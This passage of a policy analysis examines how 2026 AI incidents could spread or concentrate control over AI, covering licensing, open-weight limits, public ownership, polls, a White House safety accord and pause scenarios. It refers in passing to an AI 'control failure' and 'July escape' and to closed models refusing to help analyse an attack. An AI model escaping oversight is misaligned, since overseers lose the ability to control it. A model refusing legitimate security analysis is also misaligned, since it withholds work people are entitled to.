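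*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares two cases closer to AI models. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended all self-driving operations, federal investigators opened an inquiry, several states tightened their testing rules, and other companies cut back their road tests. The risk returned to its earlier level within 12 months. Regulators could act quickly because a few companies ran identifiable fleets under government permits. Deepfake tools, which produce fake images and videos of real people, had no such operators to regulate, because developers had copied the open-source code thousands of times before any rules existed.

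Two cases with such different harms are limited evidence, but they suggest that a government could stop a closed lab after an incident more easily than it could stop the users of an open model. If an open model were to blame, officials would probably turn to the companies that host models and rent out chips.

### How an incident could spread control

A more serious incident could spread control over AI because customers and governments would want protection against the next cut-off. Prospect, a British magazine, argued in July in *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) that the Trump administration had made the case on behalf of every adviser urging a government to develop its own AI. It expected many of these governments to build on Chinese open models. It also thought the effect could extend to cloud computing, where three American companies control 85% of Canada's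 capacity.

The response so far has been weaker than this argument implies. Few users visibly switched after June, and governments committed little new money. But the June cut-off was short and covered models that customers had just received. A six-month cut-off would be harder to wait out, especially if it covered the older models that people fell back on. A hospital might wait three weeks to resume work on a new tool, but not half a year. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little notice.

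A country can hedge without building a national frontier lab. RAND looked at futures in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and concluded that the ability to withstand and recover from them could decide whether some organisations survive. It argues that this resilience depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. A water company that keeps an open model in reserve and trains staff to work without AI for a week would become more resilient much sooner than Germany could build a frontier lab.

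An incident could also spread control because the labs themselves slow down while open developers continue.

### How an incident could concentrate control

#### Licences and fixed costs

Governments could respond to a serious control failure by requiring approval before a developer releases a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recommends doing this without waiting for a disaster. Under its proposal, developers could not offer a model through an API or publish its weights until the government could assure the public that it was safe. The government would also classify some AI research until it judged the findings safe to publish. Classification would hurt open developers most, because they depend on published methods and usually have smaller research teams than the frontier labs.

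Approval rules can also favour large firms unintentionally, because some costs are the same for companies of any size. A hypothetical $10 million compulsory safety audit would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue from the second quarter of 2026, but about a third of the most that any team can win in Germany's SPRIND contest. Governments could avoid this by exempting weak models, as Dario Amodei proposed, or by paying for the audits.

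Some people suspect the labs want such an outcome. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to welcome government involvement because they wanted to shed legal liabilities and find financial security as open-weight models squeezed their business. Karp is not a neutral critic, since Palantir sells to governments and he favours a close partnership between the state and the software industry.

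PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) recounts a related claim by the investor Marc Andreessen. He says Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he shouldn't fund startups. This is one participant's paraphrase of private meetings, reported in a strongly partisan outlet. It is at best evidence that some officials preferred a concentrated industry before any incident on the scale of July's.

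#### Limits on weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models would by itself move the risks to places that are harder to see and govern. That objection would apply to a ban on publication, which would look like the obvious remedy after an attack that relied on an open model. The paper's alternative includes making commercial distributors of open models liable for foreseeable harm, under rules modeled on the EU's revised product liability regime.

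Governments would still have some control over models that people had already downloaded. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running an open model at scale takes specialised chips, which few people can afford and which are mostly in central data centres. A government could therefore order data centres to stop running a particular model. This would affect most users of open models, because they rent them, but it would not stop a criminal group with two servers of its own. Liability would also push hosting towards large companies like Amazon and Microsoft, because a small host couldn't afford to lose a large lawsuit. Either measure would concentrate hosting but leave the weights in circulation.

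#### Public ownership

The strongest form of concentration would be a state takeover. In October, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wrote in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs.

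The US government could control the labs without buying them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how the government might bring the most advanced AI development into a single project, and takes no position on whether it should or will. The president already has legal power to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and could presumably use it to send most of the advanced chips to one project. The other labs would remain private companies but could not train a competitive model.

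Several politicians have proposed public ownership for economic reasons. On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The government would take the shares through a one-time tax on the companies' stock, and an independent commission would oversee the fund (Newsday, 2026). The bill came out before the July escape and will not pass this Congress. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He pointed to the government's stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat.

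OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which would be worth more than $60 billion at the company's November valuation. The stake would give officials little say over OpenAI's safety practices, but the Treasury would lose money if customers moved to free models. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a reason to oppose even a small stake.

A full takeover would probably be gradual. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI labs, predicts that government involvement will grow over two to five years, with officials trying milder measures first. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that a government could extend its control by adopting and enforcing restrictions from the labs' own safety policies, which already treat some models as dangerous capabilities that need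 monitoring and restricted access.

Published scenarios treat concentration and dispersal as separate possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* builds five scenarios by varying whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. It treats open weights as a protection against concentrated power only if people can defend themselves against misuse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) adds that a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. For example, restricting frontier models to trusted parties may prevent an attack but also help a small group take power. Neither source estimates how likely each future is.

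### Whom would the public trust with control?

American polls show support for government checks on AI companies, but not for any particular part of government. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

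The July escape may have changed general attitudes toward AI very little. Fifty-three percent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in Quinnipiac's March poll. People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) is especially useful because it surveyed people during the Anthropic cut-off, from 18 to 29 June. It found that 49% wanted the US government to have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, while 15% wanted the companies to have it. When asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% named the government, 14% named Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Four-fifths would let the government block the release of a risky model, a power much like the one Washington had just used.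 People abroad had more to lose and might have answered differently.

Verasight also found 69% support for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) warns that people like redistribution more in the abstract than in its details. Verasight's experiment supports this, since naming Sanders in the question lowered support to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. A proposal that a president imposed after a disaster could lose support in the same way, because it would carry the president's name.

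Public opinion is split over who should be in charge of AI. A Fox News poll of voters found that 28% favoured the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) offered only two choices and found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead and 15% the states. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. After a serious incident, a president could therefore expect broad support for acting but much less for keeping the new powers in the White House.

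These poll questions offered only governments and companies as possible authorities, so respondents who wanted universities, or anyone with a computer, to hold the models could not say so. The polls are therefore poor evidence against demand for open models, but they suggest that most voters would look to a regulator first.

### What Washington did in 2026

The administration's response to the year's incidents brought the largest labs and the White House closer together without giving officials formal power over models. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits each company to four layers of control:

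1. Monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including checks that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that tests whether this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The Accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, doesn't create a common auditor or a standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own evaluator. It also says that Congress might turn the measures into law. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so six large companies may draft the rules that smaller rivals later have to follow. The first layer would also be difficult for open-weight developers. Meta, for example, can monitor a model on its own servers, but not a copy of Muse Spark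 Open on somebody else's.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, and public interest and religious groups. A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Neither body can license a model, but after a serious incident, Congress or the president could add powers to an existing organisation led by an intelligence chief.

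Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier labs, along with regulation and international coordination. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would spread knowledge about the labs without spreading model weights, which would address worries about control failures but would not help a foreign customer who fears being cut off.

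### Responses to different kinds of incident

Whether an incident spreads or concentrates control over AI seems to depend mostly on the kind of trust the lab lost, whether an open model caused the problem or helped solve it, and whether customers had a good substitute. The rows marked "observed" describe 2026, and the others are conjecture.

| Lost trust | Part of open models | Good substitute? | Users | Governments | Funders | Basis |
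|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control failure (OpenAI, July) | Helped the victim investigate | Yes | Mostly stayed, even with OpenAI | Voluntary Accord, calls for oversight | Kept backing OpenAI, with less than it sought | Observed |
| Control failure with many deaths | None | No, because the main labs pause | Fall back on older and open models | Licences, compulsory tests, perhaps one national project | Back developers outside the pause | Conjecture |
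| Control failure with many deaths | Culprit | Yes, closed models | Companies drop the model, some owners keep copies | Limits on publishing and hosting | Favour closed labs and large hosts | Conjecture |
| Access cut-off (Anthropic, June) | Available remedy | Yes, older and rival models | Little visible switching | Asked for access back, defended older plans | Completed deals already under way | Observed |
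| Access cut-off lasting many months | Remedy | No | Run open models for essential work | Pay for local hosting and perhaps domestic labs | Back suppliers outside the country that imposed it | Conjecture |
| Abuse of position (Pentagon dispute) | None | Yes | Business customers kept buying from Anthropic | White House dropped Anthropic, a court partly blocked it | Still valued Anthropic above $1 trillion | Observed |
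| Abuse of position by a lab and state together | Remedy, if nearly as capable | No | People at risk run private copies | The state restricts copies, its opponents demand shared access | Unclear, since many depend on the state | Conjecture |

In all three observed cases, a good substitute was available and no open model caused the incident, so the year's events can't show how much either condition matters. The best small-scale evidence about substitutes comes from Hugging Face, which immediately moved its analysis of the attack to GLM 5.2 when closed models refused to do it. The nearest precedent for an incident caused by an open model is the deepfake tools, which regulators couldn't recall.

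The "many deaths" rows are the least certain because the scale of the harm could matter more than the other conditions. After a large enough disaster, a government might restrict both open and closed models, whichever kind had caused it. The prediction for incidents caused by an open model also assumes that investigators can identify the model, which Hugging Face could not do in July. If an attacker ran an open model on private servers, the public might never learn which model it was, and officials might blame whichever kind they already distrusted.

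When one country tightens its control over AI, it can spread control more widely by leading other countries to seek alternatives. The June order was an attempt by Washington to control a model it thought dangerous, and it gave foreign governments their best argument for alternatives. If a deadly control failure led the United States to license every frontier model, French and Indian customers would need American officials to approve each new release. The reason they had to hedge in June would then become permanent.

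### If closed labs pause and open developers don't

After a serious control failure, the main closed labs might pause development, voluntarily or under orders. Suppose open models are four months behind when the pause begins, and their developers keep improving them as fast as the closed labs had been improving theirs. The best open model would be one month behind after three months, level after four, and two months ahead after six.

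Outsiders who track the lag in months could miss this. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since closed labs first reached the open models' current ability, and it would still be about four months just before open models drew level. As open models improve, the date when closed labs reached the same ability moves forward as fast as the calendar does, so the lag stays at four months even as the difference in ability shrinks.

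Only developers who can make progress on their own would take the lead. A developer that relies on distillation would stall at about the level where the closed labs stopped, and might stall sooner if the pause also shut down the labs' public services. Many open developers presumably fall between the two. If they moved at half speed without new closed models to learn from, they would be two and a half months behind the closed labs three months into the pause and one month behind after six.

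The effect of a pause depends heavily on how far behind open models are when it starts. By Epoch's stricter test, they were six months behind in early 2026, so a six-month pause would only bring them level. In the long simulated cyberattacks, where the lag was almost seven months, the closed labs would still be ahead. Any unreleased models would add to their lead.

A pause also has to stop progress, not just releases. If the labs continued their research for six months and only held back new models, they would return with half a year of improvements ready. Even if they stopped training, they could still buy chips and plan their next runs, so they might quickly regain a lost lead.

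The weakest assumption may be that open developers could keep improving as quickly after catching up with the frontier labs. Following a lab that has already shown what works is easier than finding the next improvement without one. Open developers would also need enough chips, and governments would have to leave them alone. After a deadly incident, Washington could tighten chip exports to China or order American cloud companies to stop hosting the new models. It would have a strong motive, because most of the leading open models are Chinese.

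Trump has cited competition with China as his reason for not slowing AI development, and this arithmetic partly supports him if only American labs pause. It also supports a short pause, because as long as the pause is shorter than the lag, the closed labs keep their lead and their evaluators gain three months to examine the models. A pause longer than the lag would need the leading open developers, most of them in China, to join it.
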